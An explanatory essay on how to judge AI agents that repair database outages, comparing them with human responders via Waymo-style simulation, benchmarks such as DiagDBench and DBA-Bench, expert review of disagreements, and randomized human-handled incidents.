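These results are hard to interpret without a good human standard. The driver in a fatal crash may have been drunk or looking at a phone, so doing better than that driver isn't much of an achievement. In 2022, Waymo therefore added a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The researchers based the model's reaction time on how people respond in real traffic, counting from the moment the situation would start to surprise an attentive driver. This limits hindsight bias, because the model can't brake before a person would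 have had a reason to.

In a small set of the reconstructed crashes, the model of an attentive driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and lowered the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and lowered the risk by 93%. The model is a much higher standard than the people who crashed, and the software did modestly better than the model.

Waymo ran the comparison itself, and any such simulation has to assume how other road users would have reacted. Starting from fatal crashes also favours the software, because these are situations that human drivers handled badly. They leave out the far more common situations where a person avoided a crash that the software might have caused, and only driving on real roads can reveal those situations. A 2025 study by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries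 than expected of human drivers over the same distance.

Outage records have the same gap. They contain the alerts that turned into incidents, but rarely the times when an engineer saw a strange graph and correctly left it alone. An agent tested only on outages could score very well and still cause new ones by acting when it shouldn't.

### Rebuilding outages

Software teams can copy Waymo's method if they turn the record of an outage into a running system that has the same fault. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this for databases, partly from a company's real incident records. A language model reads the user's complaint, the diagnosis and the steps people took. It then sets up a database in an isolated container and writes a script that causes the fault and a workload that shows the symptoms. An agent can repair the copy in its own way, and the benchmark compares the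 workload's performance after the repair with its performance on a healthy database.

Such a copy lets developers see the effects of a repair that no responder tried, but the reconstruction can be wrong. In some drafts, the complaint described corrupted tables when the script had only removed indexes and held locks. Zhao, Kang and colleagues filtered out such cases and had experts review and correct the rest, which left 454 cases for testing.

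Developers can also grade a repair before and after it runs. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) does this with faults in a database of about 600,000 transactions. It first checks whether the agent recognised the fault and chose the right rows to correct, then applies the correction and measures the recovery. On-call developers could use the same two scores to tell which proposals worked despite differing from the engineer's and which were wrong.

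A company could also borrow the idea of a model driver and compare the agent with an engineer who sees the alert at once, follows the current playbook and makes no mistakes, with reaction times taken from past incidents. This would be fairer than comparing the agent with whoever was on call, who may have been asleep.

### People and agents repairing the same databases

In *DBA-Bench*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave human database administrators and eight automated systems the same 106 faults in running PostgreSQL databases. A repair passed if it measurably restored the database or removed the fault without breaking safety rules. Several different repairs could pass, so the systems didn't have to match what the administrators did.

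| | Safe repairs |
|---|---|
| Human administrators | 93.4% |
| Best automated system | 17.9% |
| Average of the eight automated systems | 12.4% |

The people safely repaired 99 of the 106 faults, while the best system safely repaired 19. Across 848 automated runs, the systems diagnosed the fault correctly 32.7% of the time and achieved the required outcome 19.6% of the time. More than a third of the repairs that achieved the outcome were unsafe. The share of safe repairs fell from 19.6% on easy faults to 7.6% on hard ones.

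The human response was a demanding standard for this kind of work in July 2026, though newer models may do better. On DiagDBench, published in November, the best agent used GPT-6 Astra and scored 56.24 out of 100, while most agents scored below 45. These scores can't be compared with the 93.4% because they combine the success of the repair with a language model's rating of the agent's report, and the designers picked cases that were difficult for a reference agent.

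### When the agent becomes better than the responders

If agents become as good as people, golden answers taken from people will start to hold them back. Suppose engineers choose the right repair 90% of the time, their choices become the labels, and the company requires a 95% match before an agent may act alone. An agent that is always right will match only 90% of the labels and be rejected, while one that copies every human choice, including the mistakes, will be promoted. Having experts verify the labels raises the score a correct agent can reach, but only where the experts notice the mistake.

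Developers can find out whether an agent makes better choices than people by reviewing the incidents where they disagree. Suppose the agent and the responders chose differently in 150 of 1,000 incidents. Experts who don't know which choice came from whom judge the agent right in 90 and the people right in 60. The other 850 incidents don't affect the comparison, because both made the same choice. The agent is therefore ahead by 30 incidents in 1,000, or 3 percentage points, and the experts had to review only 150 cases. Developers could check the experts' judgments by recreating some of the 150 outages and trying both repairs.

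A company with enough incidents can also compare outcomes without golden answers. Google ran an A/B test of a tool that suggests a likely cause to the engineer during an outage, and the tool shortened the average time to end an incident by 10%, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. They credit Google's immense scale with making such tests possible, and few companies have that many incidents.

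### When people stop handling incidents

There will be fewer human examples as agents take over more incidents, and the examples may become less useful even sooner if engineers see the agent's proposals before they act. Zhao asks medical researchers to check whether a system's recommendations change the data that will be used to train its successors.

Suppose the agent later handles 950 of 1,000 incidents alone and passes the 50 it can't solve to engineers. Those 50 will be the hardest, so the agent's success rate will look better than the engineers' even if the agent and the engineers are equally skilled. The only record of how the other 950 were handled will be what the agent did. If developers use that record as the standard for the next version, they will reward that version for repeating the agent's habits.

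Google's AI Operator needs examples of how experts investigated past incidents, both for testing and to guide its reasoning about similar ones, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. These examples will become outdated as Google's software changes. Yet Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially. They expect engineers to design safety limits and curate golden data instead, but they don't explain how engineers will keep the judgment to do so once they rarely handle outages.

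"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 essay by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this difficulty. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with the hard ones, for which the operator gets less practice. Google's plan for level 3 autonomy divides work this way, since people still handle new problems that need several steps. If engineers get worse through lack of practice, an agent that hasn't changed will appear to improve relative to them.

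A company could slow this by reserving a small random share of incidents for people, while the agent runs in shadow mode with its proposals hidden. At ten outages a day, reserving 5% would produce about 180 new human examples a year. If people took ten minutes longer than the agent each time, customers would have about 30 extra hours of outages a year. Random assignment would make the two groups of incidents comparable, and the developers would know the probability of each assignment instead of having to guess it. They would probably want to exclude outages where ten minutes could do serious harm, so they wouldn't learn how people compare with the agent in those cases.

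Engineers can also practise in sandboxes, which produces human trajectories for every planted fault without affecting customers. But drills include only faults that somebody thought of, and engineers who know that no customers are waiting may investigate more patiently than they would during a real incident at night.
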